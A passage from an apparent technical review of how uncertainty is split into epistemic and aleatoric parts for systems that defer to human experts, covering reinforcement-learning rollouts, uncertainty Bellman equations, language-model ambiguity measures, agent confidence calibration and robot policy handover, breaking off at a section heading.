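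Assuming independence is appealing partly because it takes less computation. Computation for Hewing and colleagues' exact sampling method grows with the cube of the number of steps, and for their approximate method it grows with the square. Computation for methods that assume independence grows only in proportion to the number of steps. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), a review, also notes that sampling whole trajectories becomes hard over long horizons.

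Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, seem to make the opposite complaint, that redrawing the network produces too much variance. Both complaints are right, by different standards. In the ten-step example, the real environment has one true $p$ and a variance of 1.6. Redrawing gives 2.5, which is too much for simulating that environment and far too little for measuring our total uncertainty about the outcome.

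Their method, Infoprop, combines the networks' predictions into one estimate of the noise and tracks how much the networks' disagreement has corrupted the simulation so far. When the corruption passes a threshold, the simulation stops. A deferral rule could use such a running total to detect small uncertainties that add up over many steps but would not be noticeable at any single step. But Infoprop assumes that, wherever the model is used, its predictions are unbiased and its noise estimate is not too low.

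### Carrying the variance backwards

Epistemic uncertainty can also be carried through many steps without simulation. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the return from the value. The return is the sum of rewards that one patient gets, and it varies because of noise. The value is the average return in a given environment, and it varies only because we don't know which environment is the real one. The variance of the value is therefore the epistemic uncertainty we want to estimate.

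An uncertainty Bellman equation calculates this variance backwards from the last step, as the ordinary Bellman equation does for the value. O'Donoghue and colleagues introduced one in 2018 that gives only an upper bound on the variance, and Zhou and colleagues tightened that bound in 2020. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact version.

We can derive it by calculating one variance in two ways. Fix the policy, and let $P$ be an environment drawn from the posterior, $V_P(s)$ its value in state $s$, and $\bar P$ the average transition probabilities. Let $\bar V(s)$ and $U(s)$ be the mean and variance of $V_P(s)$ over the posterior. The variance we calculate is that of $V_P(s')$, when we draw an environment and then draw the next state $s'$ from it.

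If we condition on the environment first, the average of $V_P(s')$ over next states is $V_P(s)$ minus the present reward. Assuming we know the reward, the variance is

$$U(s)+\mathbb E_P\big[\operatorname{Var}_{s'\sim P}V_P(s')\big].$$

If we condition on the next state first, and if the values of later states are unrelated to the transition probabilities in $s$, the same variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}_{s'\sim\bar P}\bar V(s')+\sum_{s'}\bar P(s'\mid s)\,U(s').$$

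Setting the two equal gives

$$U(s)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{s'\sim\bar P}\bar V(s')-\mathbb E_P\big[\operatorname{Var}_{s'\sim P}V_P(s')\big]}_{\text{local term}}+\sum_{s'}\bar P(s'\mid s)\,U(s'),$$

which is Luis and colleagues' equation without a discount for later rewards. The local term covers the present step, and the sum passes on the uncertainty of later steps.

Zhou and colleagues' equation has the same sum but a different local term, $\operatorname{Var}_P\big(\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\bar V(s')\big)$, which is the variance of the expected next value when the later values are fixed at their averages. To see why the equation overstates the variance, suppose that two next states are known to be equally likely, and that their values are independent, with the same mean and a variance of 1 each. The present value is the average of the two, so its variance is ¼ + ¼ = ½. Zhou and colleagues'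 local term is zero because the transition probabilities are known, and the sum is 1, so their equation gives 1 instead of ½. The sum is too large because it counts the randomness of where the patient lands as ignorance about the value. The correct local term is −½, which removes the excess.

Luis and colleagues prove that the older local term is never smaller than the correct one. In their small example with two unknown probabilities, the true variance is 15.7 and the older equation gives 21.3, about 36% too high. The two terms are equal when the policy and the dynamics are deterministic, because there is then no noise to inflate the older term.

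The derivation works only if the values of later states are unrelated to the present transition probabilities. Luis and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that the unknowns in different states are independent and that no state recurs within an episode. If the steps in the ten-step example share one $p$, both equations still add 0.09 per step and give 0.9, but the true epistemic variance is 9, so the older equation's "upper bound" is ten times too low.

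Luis and colleagues call the second assumption harmless because one can meet it by adding the time to the state, so that the same condition at six months and at twelve months becomes two states. This works only when the unknown probabilities differ from step to step. If the dynamics are constant, the two states share the same unknown probabilities, which violates the first assumption. SLTD's posterior meets both assumptions because it has independent probabilities for every state, action and time, so the corrected equation could give the variance of SLTD's value over all remaining steps.

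The extended paper, *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023), reports that when the assumptions fail, negative local terms can produce a negative variance. The researchers therefore raise negative terms to zero, which again gives an overestimate. With neural networks, they found the local terms too small to learn from and replaced them with the variance across the ensemble's values, which is also an overestimate. The estimates still guided exploration well, even in a grid of rooms where states recur. But exploration mostly depends on where uncertainty is greater, while a doctor reading an explanation would take the number as the actual amount of uncertainty.

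### Exact returns, sampled environments

Valdettaro and Faisal avoid these independence assumptions by conditioning on a whole environment. Their 2024 method applies to problems with finitely many states, constant dynamics, known rewards and a fixed policy. For each environment drawn from the posterior, it calculates the exact mean and variance of the return without simulating patients.

Let $\mathbf T$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, $\mathbf r$ the vector of rewards, and $\gamma$ a discount slightly below 1 that each further step applies to later rewards. Writing the Bellman equation for all states together and solving it gives the values,

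$$\mathbf v=(\mathbf I-\gamma\mathbf T)^{-1}\mathbf r.$$

For the variance, the law of total variance applies again, this time conditioning on the next state. The variance of the return from state $i$ is the spread in value caused by where the patient goes next, plus the discounted average of the variances from there. With $d_i$ for that spread, the solution is

$$\mathbf{var}=(\mathbf I-\gamma^2\mathbf T)^{-1}\mathbf d,\qquad d_i=\sum_j T_{ij}\,(r_i+\gamma v_j)^2-v_i^2.$$

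The aleatoric part is the average of these variances over the sampled environments, and the epistemic part is the variance of the values. In the ten-step example with a shared $p$, one environment has a mean of 2 and the other a mean of 8, and both have a variance of 1.6, so the epistemic part is 9 and the aleatoric part is 1.6.

Computing each environment's mean exactly matters most when the epistemic part is small. Estimating each mean from $M$ simulated runs adds roughly the aleatoric variance divided by $M$ to the epistemic estimate. With an aleatoric variance of about 26, as in SLTD's chain, a hundred runs per environment would add about 0.26 unless one corrected for it. That is more than the entire epistemic part of 0.233 that Joshi and colleagues reported.

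Valdettaro and Faisal tested the method on a small grid where a random push sometimes moves the agent down. As expected, the epistemic part fell as they added data, and the aleatoric part was higher when pushes were more frequent. The slowest step is inverting a matrix for each sampled environment, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states. They consider this computation worthwhile for problems with fewer than about 1,000 states.

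They also write that changing dynamics make simulated episodes necessary, and cite SLTD as the example. This claim seems too strong. If an episode has a fixed number of steps and finitely many states, one can calculate the mean and variance backwards from the last step, using each step's own transition probabilities. SLTD already does this for the mean, so an exact split for its chain would take little extra work.

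Even an exactly calculated split is unreliable if the posterior is poor. Valdettaro and Faisal applied their approach to records of sepsis patients, grouped into 752 states. When they chose a uniform prior by a standard statistical criterion, transitions came out almost random in the posterior. That prior adds 0.072 imaginary patients for each possible next state, or about 54 in all. The data can include as few as five uses of a treatment in a given state, in which case the imaginary patients outnumber the real ones by more than ten to one. A second prior, which allowed only death and the next states seen in the records, gave quite different values. With so few records, the split depends heavily on the choice of prior.

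### Errors that repeat and dynamics that change

A model of the wrong form causes more error over a long horizon. Suppose every network in an ensemble gives each step a 70% chance of success, when the true chance is 80%. For one step, the squared error is 0.01. Over ten steps, the ensemble predicts 7 successes instead of 8, and the squared error is 1. The squared error has grown a hundredfold and the noise variance only tenfold, but the epistemic estimate is still zero because the networks agree. This error is the deployment gap again, and it grows with the square of the horizon, as the contribution of a shared unknown does.

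Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, recommend using a model only where its epistemic uncertainty is low. They say epistemic uncertainty is a good guide to the model's error if the model has "sufficient model capacity", meaning it can represent the real dynamics. In the example above, the model can't represent them or hasn't learned to, and a limit on epistemic uncertainty would allow every step.

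A common modeling error is to assume that dynamics are constant when they change over time. For the HIV patient's pills, a model with this assumption would settle on 0.75, between the true values of 0.9 and 0.6. With 100 patients per period, its epistemic variance is about 0.0009, but its squared error in each period is about 0.0225, or 24 times as much. Data from more patients would reduce the variance but not the error.

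Estimating each period separately removes this bias, but each estimate then uses only half the data. For the second period, the separate estimate has an expected squared error of $0.24/n$ with $n$ patients per period, and the pooled estimate has $0.0825/n+0.0225$. The pooled estimate is better only with fewer than seven patients per period. SLTD always uses separate estimates, but an HIV clinic with a rare drug combination could easily have too few patients at each step for them to be accurate. Joshi and colleagues mention that knowing how the dynamics change would allow better use of the data. That knowledge would also link the unknowns at different steps, and the decomposition would have to account for the link.

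### Who acts after the deferral

Both parts of the split also depend on what happens after the system hands over. Suppose that at each of the ten steps the clinician can choose a standard treatment, which is known to work half the time, or a new one, whose success probability is either 0.2 at every step or 0.8 at every step. In each row below, the system defers in the same state and with the same records.

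| What the clinician does | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the standard treatment throughout | 0 | 2.5 | 0% |
| Uses the new treatment throughout | 9 | 1.6 | 85% |
| Tries the new treatment once and keeps it only if it works | 2.72 | 3.17 | 46% |

The third clinician does best, with 5.8 expected successes against 5 for the others. This suggests that the split depends on more than the patient and the data, since neither has changed. SLTD models the later decisions with an estimated expert policy and its own rule for future deferrals. If the real clinician acts differently, the split's two numbers describe a course of treatment the patient won't receive.

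A clinician's accuracy may also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The paper shows that the best deferral rule still compares the expert with the model, as Mozannar and Sontag's does, but uses the expert's accuracy at that time. If an expert's accuracy on an image fell from 83% to 72%, a model that is 78% sure should defer the image in the early morning and classify it itself in the late morning. No split of the model's uncertainty could explain the different decisions, because that uncertainty hasn't changed.

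Mou and colleagues compare two ways of learning this rule. One trains a separate deferral score for each time step, much as SLTD trains separate dynamics, so it has no score for steps beyond those in training. The other is a recurrent network that carries information forward, including whether the expert was right on the last case whose answer the system knows. On images, chest X-rays and hate speech, both beat a rule that ignores time, although the experts were simulated. A difficulty specific to the recurrent version is that the system learns about the expert only from the cases it defers.

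*Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forecasts a quantity such as demand and may pay to consult one of several experts. The system models the unknowns the experts share separately from those particular to each, so consulting one expert also updates its estimates for the others. If two experts' forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, seeing one reduces the variance of the other by 0.8², or 64%. On three real datasets, the system had a lower average cost than eight alternatives that learn which expert to consult from past results.

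Montreuil and colleagues contrast their setting with deferral as control, citing SLTD. In their setting, consulting a forecaster changes what the system observes but not the demand. In SLTD, handing a patient to a clinician changes the treatment and therefore the patient's later states, so the split depends on the policy.

A deferral can also affect later patients by using up the expert's time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* models experts with a queue and derives the best policy from a Bellman equation. Under this policy, the system defers when its expected loss on a case exceeds a threshold that depends on the time and the number of cases already waiting. The system can therefore defer one case and keep an identical one, with the same epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, because the queue was longer when one arrived.

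## What happens to the split in language models and agents?

A language model also works in steps, writing its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The choice of which unknowns to hold fixed therefore comes up again. Language adds a new difficulty, because differently worded answers can mean the same thing and a question can have several meanings.

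### Tokens and whole answers

Suppose an ensemble of two models writes two tokens, each of which is "yes" or "no". The first model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 both times, and the second gives it 0.1. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, compare two ways of combining such models:

$$P_{\text{whole}}(y\mid x)=\mathbb E_h\Big[\prod_l p_h(y_l\mid y_{<l},x)\Big],\qquad P_{\text{token}}(y\mid x)=\prod_l\mathbb E_h\big[p_h(y_l\mid y_{<l},x)\big].$$

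The first averages the probabilities of whole answers, and the second averages the probabilities of each token and then multiplies those averages. For "yes, yes", the first gives (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41 and the second gives 0.5² = 0.25.

The two ways of averaging differ because the first token is evidence about which model is right. After a "yes", the first model should get nine times the weight of the second, so the chance of another "yes" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Averaging at every token leaves the weights equal and gives 0.5, which is the same mistake as redrawing the network at every step of a simulation. Malinin and Gales point out that only whole-answer averaging fits the formulas for uncertainty about a whole answer, which assume that one model produced all the tokens.

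| | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token alone | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Both tokens, averaging whole answers | 1.68 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Both tokens, averaging at each token | 2.00 | 0.94 | 1.06 |

The last row can't be right. There are only two models and they are equally likely, so observations can provide at most 1 bit of information about which is correct.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible answers of 20 tokens, too many to add up their probabilities. Engineers instead generate a few answers and average the token-level uncertainties along each one, dividing by length so that long answers don't look uncertain merely because they are long. Malinin and Gales show that this estimate approaches the right value for total uncertainty as one generates more answers. The estimate of mutual information doesn't approach the right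 value if the answers come from the ensemble's combined prediction. They propose another measure of disagreement that does converge with those answers, but subtracting it from the total doesn't leave a clean aleatoric part, so it can rank answers but can't supply the two numbers that an explanation would show.

Most language models are a single network. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that if one treats that network as the only possible model, the mutual information is zero and all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric, even when the model is uncertain because it lacks a fact.

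One way around this is to estimate how much a prediction would change if the network's weights were slightly different. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty this way at every token of a model's written reasoning, alongside two aleatoric measures. The paper uses the shape of the resulting curves to predict whether the final answer will be correct, with an AUROC of up to 0.807. (AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The first 300 tokens were enough for 0.801. The aleatoric measures alone reached up to 0.78 and the epistemic measure slightly less, so detecting errors did not depend much on the epistemic part. The five models were small, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

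### One step ahead or several

As in the two-coin example, a single outcome can't separate noise from ignorance. Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025) extend this point to models that predict sequences in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*. The sequences are exchangeable, meaning the order of outcomes carries no information, as with the results of similar patients in a trial.

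Suppose each patient's fall in blood pressure varies around an unknown average effect. Let $\sigma^2$ be the model's uncertainty about that average and $\tau^2$ the variation between patients. The model's prediction for the next patient has variance $\sigma^2+\tau^2$, and nothing in that prediction reveals how much comes from each. Now let the model generate $T$ patients in a row and feed each generated result back in as if a doctor had observed it. The variance of their average is

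$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T y_t\Big)=\sigma^2+\frac{\tau^2}{T},$$

because the patients share one unknown average effect, while their individual variation partly cancels. If one drug has $\sigma^2=1$ and $\tau^2=9$ and another has the reverse, the next-patient variance is 10 for both. With ten generated patients, the variance of the average is 1.9 for the first drug and 9.1 for the second. In principle two generated patients suffice, since the covariance between them is $\sigma^2$. This is the same information that Johnson and colleagues obtained from pairs of labels, except that it now comes from the model's own predictions and is only as good as they are.

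Mittal and colleagues found that generating several steps led to better decisions than looking one step ahead, both when choosing which cases to label and when choosing which uncertain option to try. They also examined transformers (the usual architecture of language models) modified to ignore the order of earlier outcomes. They proved that these modifications don't guarantee exchangeable predictions, and the modified models did worse than ordinary ones in synthetic tests.

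The result doesn't carry over directly to text. The words of a sentence are not exchangeable, so a longer answer isn't equivalent to a longer series of patients. Asking the same question a hundred times in separate conversations doesn't help either, because it only measures the model's distribution of first answers more precisely. A closer counterpart is iterative prompting, which adds the model's earlier answers to the prompt and repeats the question. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) includes it in a comparison of six uncertainty measures, and notes that it assumes noise shows up as answers that don't depend on earlier ones. This assumption could fail if a model repeats an earlier answer just because it is in the prompt.

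### Many wordings of one answer

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of France ten times. It writes "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "The capital of France is Paris" three times. The entropy of these strings is 1.57 bits, although the model has given the same answer every time. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, fixes this by using a second model to group answers that imply each other and then computing the entropy of the groups, which here is zero.

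Grouping treats any two answers as either the same or different. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025) object in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* that this ignores differences of degree, such as those between "extremely high", "somewhat high" and "moderate" temperatures. They build a matrix of the similarities between answers, divide it by the number of answers and compute the entropy of its eigenvalues. For two answers with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. The entropy is 1 bit for unrelated answers ($s = 0$), 0.47 bits for answers with a similarity of 0.8 and 0 for identical answers ($s = 1$).

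Both measures remove differences of wording, but neither shows why answers with different meanings remain.

### The same formula with the labels exchanged

When someone asks who has won the most World Series, they may mean a team or a player. Hou and colleagues proposed a way to detect this in 2024, which Walha and colleagues describe and build on. The method asks a language model for several clarified versions of the question and collects answers to each. With $c$ for the clarification, it splits the entropy of the answers as

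$$H(y\mid x)=\mathbb E_c\big[H(y\mid x,c)\big]+I(y;c\mid x).$$

This is the formula for an ensemble with clarifications in place of models, but the names of the terms change places.

| What varies | Average entropy once it is fixed | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| The interpretation of the question | Epistemic | Aleatoric |

If the two readings are equally likely and the model assigns all its probability to a different answer for each, the total uncertainty is 1 bit. All of it is mutual information, so the method attributes it to the question. If the question is clear and the model assigns equal probability to the same two answers for every rephrasing, the total is again 1 bit, but the mutual information is zero, so the method attributes the uncertainty to the model.

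Exchanging the two labels is legitimate, because learning which model is right would remove ignorance, while learning what the person meant would remove ambiguity. But anyone who reads "epistemic: 0.6 bits" needs to know which method produced it, because the same term of the formula can be a reason for opposite actions.

The term that Hou and colleagues call epistemic can also include something else. "Name an animal that lives in the desert" is clear and has many right answers, so a well-informed model will vary its answer, and the method will count the variation as ignorance. An ensemble could separate the two by fixing both the interpretation and the model:

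$$H(y)=\underbrace{I(y;c)}_{\text{ambiguity}}+\underbrace{I(y;h\mid c)}_{\text{ignorance}}+\underbrace{H(y\mid c,h)}_{\text{remaining variety}}.$$

This follows from applying the entropy formula twice. It requires answers from several models to several clarifications, which would be expensive.

### Ignorance that leaks into the ambiguity estimate

Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue that the method shouldn't use the model's answers to estimate ambiguity at all, because the model's ignorance also affects those answers and can make the estimate too high or too low.

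The question "When did the series The Office end?" could refer to the American or the British version. A model that knows only the American date may give it for both. The answers then don't depend on the clarification, so the mutual information is zero and the question looks unambiguous. A model may also answer differently when two clarifications use different words for the same thing. The mutual information is then positive, although the question has only one meaning.

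Nahum and colleagues prove that when the model knows a single, different answer to each interpretation, the mutual information equals the entropy of the interpretations, so the answers add nothing to the measure. Their method therefore generates clarifications, groups those with the same meaning and measures the entropy of the groups. On three benchmarks of ambiguous questions, this raised the average AUROC for detecting ambiguity from 0.609 to 0.633 and used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens.

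The saving is more impressive than the improvement, since 0.633 is much closer to guessing than to reliable detection. The objection also applies in part to their own method, because a model with no information about the British series can't list it as an interpretation. Nahum and colleagues acknowledge that both approaches depend on the quality of the clarifications.

### A single score fails in two directions

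Comparing these sources of uncertainty requires questions that differ only in the source. For *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to draft 539 sets of three related questions and had people check them. The first question in each set has one right answer. The second, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," has several and accepts any of them. The third leaves out key details from the first, so nobody could answer it without asking what it refers to.

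They tested 16 uncertainty measures on five language models. For each measure, they discarded the most uncertain answers first and tracked the quality of the rest. A score of 1 means the result matched discarding the worst answers first, and 0 means it matched discarding at random. For the third kind of question, only a request for clarification counted as correct. The table shows the scores for four of the measures, averaged over the models.

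| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 measures got worse when there was a source of uncertainty other than missing knowledge. Having several right answers raises the uncertainty scores. If eight answers are equally good, each has a probability of 1/8 and the entropy is 3 bits, although none of them would be a mistake. Ambiguity lowered the scores because the models almost never asked for clarification. They settled on one interpretation and answered it consistently, so their uncertainty scores were lower on ambiguous questions than on questions they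 got wrong.

A deferral rule with one threshold could therefore send the harmless question about desert animals to a person and leave the unanswerable one to the model. The five models answer without first writing out their reasoning, and newer models may ask for clarification more often.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues found a related pattern in questions that people had actually asked. High uncertainty scores went with high error rates on unambiguous questions, but on ambiguous ones the error rate was about the same whether the score was low or high. Training separate error predictors for the two kinds of question raised the result for some uncertainty measures by more than 0.1 on the scale used in the table. So separating ambiguity from other sources of uncertainty can help even when the only goal is to know which answers to distrust.

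### Vague medical questions

"Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" is hard to answer safely without knowing the person's age, symptoms or other medicines. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, built a system that detects such questions before it answers. They took clear questions from three medical datasets and had a language model write vaguer versions, for example by leaving out clinical details. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the clear questions from the vague ones using the answering model's activations. If the probe's score exceeds 0.5, the system asks for more information.

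The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 1.00 across four open models and three test sets. To measure the benefit, Liu and colleagues gave the system vague questions and replaced each one that the probe flagged with its clear original, as if the patient had supplied the details. Accuracy rose by 9.48 percentage points on average. The smallest gain was from 36.4% to 41.2%, and the largest from 56.4% to 73.9%. When they used the models' own statements instead of the probe to choose which questions to clarify, accuracy rose by only about 3.7 points.

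This experiment is better evidence for the value of a clear question than for the value of the probe. Every test question was vague, so a system that always asked for clarification would have received the clear version every time, and the experiment did not penalize unnecessary requests. Real patients may also not know the missing details. A useful further test would mix clear and vague questions and penalize each request.

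There is also reason to doubt that the probe detects ambiguity in general. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained similar classifiers on ambiguous questions that people had asked naturally and got an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, but on two other datasets it was 0.60 or lower. Discussing an earlier study, they warn that a probe trained on original and rewritten questions may pick up differences in wording. A language model wrote all the vague questions in the medical dataset, so the probe could be partly recognising that model's style.

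The probe's score isn't an uncertainty as the formulas define it, either. Liu and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of the true answers, but they train the probe on the labels "clear" and "vague". Its score has no epistemic counterpart and isn't part of a total uncertainty.

### Ask, retrieve or defer

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by searching files or sending messages. Problems that need different responses could produce the same uncertainty score. Suppose a doctor tells an agent to send a patient's results to Dr Smith. If two doctors have that name, the agent should ask which one to send them to. If it doesn't know Dr Smith's address, it should look in the hospital directory. If the records conflict about whether the patient agreed to share the results, and the doctor doesn't know either, neither a question nor a search will settle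 it, so the agent should defer to someone with the authority or knowledge to decide.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* recommends similar responses and adds three sources of uncertainty that don't fit the two-part split well. Tools can return wrong or outdated results, early mistakes can carry over into later steps, and several agents can agree because they share a fault. Tool errors, for example, fit the split badly because they are noise to the agent, yet the agent may be able to reduce them by repeating the query or checking another source.

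If the agent decides to ask, it still has to choose a question. Under one rule described in the survey, the agent asks the question with the highest expected information gain about what the user wants, and only if that gain outweighs the disruption to the user. For example, with four equally likely recipients, a question that splits them into two pairs has an expected gain of 1 bit, while one that separates a single recipient from the other three has an expected gain of 0.81 bits.

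Information isn't the only thing at stake, however. Let $U$ be the value of the final result and $h_t$ the history so far. The survey, following earlier work, defines the advantage of an intervention $i$, such as deferring, as

$$A_i(h_t)=\mathbb E[U\mid \text{do } i,\,h_t]-\mathbb E[U\mid\text{continue},\,h_t].$$

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of opening the wrong file, with a loss of 1, and a 20% chance of emailing results to the wrong person, with a loss of 50. The expected losses are 0.2 and 10. If deferring has a loss of 2 and always prevents the mistake, the agent should defer only on the email. Both actions are equally uncertain, and the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty could also be the same. The decisions differ because sending an email, unlike opening a file, can't be undone. The agent must therefore defer before it sends the email, and even a good uncertainty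 estimate is useless if it arrives after that.

### Calibrated steps and uncalibrated runs

An agent's confidence is calibrated if, among all the steps it gives a 70% chance of success, 70% succeed. Even when the confidences are calibrated, multiplying them across steps can give the wrong chance that the whole run succeeds. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* uses a coin example to show why.

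Suppose a run has two steps, and each succeeds half the time, depending on the same toss of a fair coin. The agent gives each step a confidence of 1/2, which is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 1/4. With these same step confidences, the run succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails.

The range widens in longer runs. If twenty steps each succeed 95% of the time, multiplying their success rates gives 36% for the whole run. The true rate is 95% if all the failures fall in the same runs, and 0% if no run has more than one failure. The exact calculation multiplies each step's probability of success given that all the earlier steps succeeded.

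One could avoid the problem by counting a step as successful only if the run can still succeed afterwards. According to the survey, nobody can observe this during the run, and estimating it is as hard as estimating whether the run will succeed.

The survey also reports experiments on real runs. In the first, an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B searched documents to answer 300 questions and at each step stated the probability that its final answer would be correct. It was right 65.7% of the time. The gap between its stated probability and its actual success rate averaged 0.125, but its direction changed during the run. The stated probability was 0.17 too low at the first step and 0.32 too high by the sixth. Applying one correction to all the stated probabilities reduced the average gap to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 71.7% of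 the same questions correctly, but its average gap was larger, at 0.248.

The second experiment used simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps. The table shows the stated probability minus the actual success rate, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| | Success rate of runs | Forecast for the run, steps 1–10 | Forecast for the run, steps 41–50 | Confidence in single steps, early and late |
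|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | −0.12 | +0.42 | −0.23 and −0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | +0.30 | +0.83 | −0.11 and −0.13 |

Late in the runs, both models were too pessimistic about single steps and far too optimistic about the whole run. The overoptimism arose partly because successful agents usually finish early, so the runs that reach step 41 are mostly failing, and the models didn't lower their forecasts enough to reflect this. A deferral rule based only on confidence in single steps would have missed this overoptimism.

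In a third test, models answered chains of four unrelated questions, and overconfidence in single answers distorted the product of their confidences more than dependence between steps did. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the product. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence in single answers accounted for 0.468 of the error in the product, and dependence had an effect of only 0.048. Dependence was stronger in the household tasks, where each action affects the next, but only under some definitions of a successful step. Dependence can make the product wrong, as in the coin example, but an agent's designers should probably first check whether its step confidences are calibrated.

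### Robots that hand over to a better policy

Robot policies allow a direct test of deferral based on epistemic uncertainty, because researchers can rerun the same situation with a stronger policy in control. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test in simulation with SmolVLA, a model that turns camera images, a written instruction and the robot's position into movements. The stronger policy has the same design but was trained on more demonstrations. It is close to the expert assumed in setting the epistemic threshold, who sees the same inputs but knows more about how to act on them.

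Their score compares a new situation with those in the training demonstrations, using the model's internal representations. Let $\mathbf k$ hold the similarities between the new situation and each training situation, and $K$ the similarities among the training situations. The score is

$$u=1-\mathbf k^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf k,$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant. With one training situation and a negligible $\lambda$, this is $1-k^2$, which is 0 for an identical situation, 0.75 at a similarity of 0.5 and 1 for an unrelated one. The formula contains no outcomes. It needs only one policy, and the faster version of the score took about a fiftieth of the time of one based on disagreement between two policies.

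Keller and colleagues measured how much each score improved success when used to choose which situations to hand over. On their scale, 0 is the result of choosing at random and 1 is the result of choosing with hindsight.

| Score | All tasks together | Within each task | Within each task, altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to training, at the output stage | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Similarity to training, at the input stage | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
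| Disagreement between two policies | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Number of demonstrations of the task | 0.52 | – | – |

Across tasks, counting demonstrations did as well as any estimate of uncertainty, much as counting labels nearly matched the epistemic score in the LLM-judge study. The estimates are still useful for a new task, where no count is available. Within a task, all the estimates were weak. The standard starting positions differ little, and after some further training, 44% of the variation in outcomes occurred between repeats of exactly the same situation.

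The scores worked much better when the researchers altered the inputs, for example by blacking out a camera or rewording the instruction. The stronger policy for this test had trained on the same kinds of alteration, which favours handing over to it. Even so, an unfamiliar input was not enough reason to hand over. With the wrist camera blacked out, the stronger policy succeeded half the time and the weaker one never did. When something hid the target object from the main camera, the stronger policy did 9 percentage points worse. Mild image noise was detectable but harmless.

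The similarity score can also help identify the source of epistemic uncertainty. Keller and colleagues scored each camera, the instruction and the robot's position separately. When they translated the instruction into German, the instruction score detected the change perfectly, while the scores for the unprocessed camera images stayed at chance. When they gave the robot a familiar instruction for objects that weren't in the scene, none of the separate scores detected the mismatch, but scores that combined the inputs did. A robot could use these scores to ask someone to check its wrist camera or reword a command, although the researchers have not yet tested whether such requests help.

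## Does the split help the person who takes over?

A robot that can identify which of its cameras looks unfamiliar gives a person something to check. Two entropy figures for a patient are much less specific. Suppose a doctor takes over the patient for whom five networks gave relapse probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.26. The screen could show any of these messages (the clinical details in the last one are invented):

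| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Total only | Chance of relapse 70%. Uncertainty 0.88 bits out of a possible 1. |
| Split | Chance of relapse 70%. Estimated noise 0.53 bits. Disagreement among five networks 0.35 bits. |
| Split with its cause | Chance of relapse 70%, but five networks range from 26% to 99%. They disagree about the effect of the low platelet count. Outcomes also vary more among patients without a recent scan, and this patient has none. |

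From the total uncertainty alone, the doctor knows only that the case is hard for the model. The split adds a reason to doubt the 70%, but the doctor still can't tell what makes the networks' predictions differ. If the doctor knows the cause, the two obvious next steps are to ask a colleague who knows what a low platelet count means in this disease and to order a scan.

Even the longest message leaves out how well the doctor is likely to do. If the decision is between two treatments, the message also needs to compare them, which SLTD's split of the variance doesn't do. If there are several possible diagnoses, the doctor needs to know which ones are in doubt, because confusing two harmless skin lesions matters less than confusing a harmless one with a melanoma.

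### Which inputs cause the disagreement

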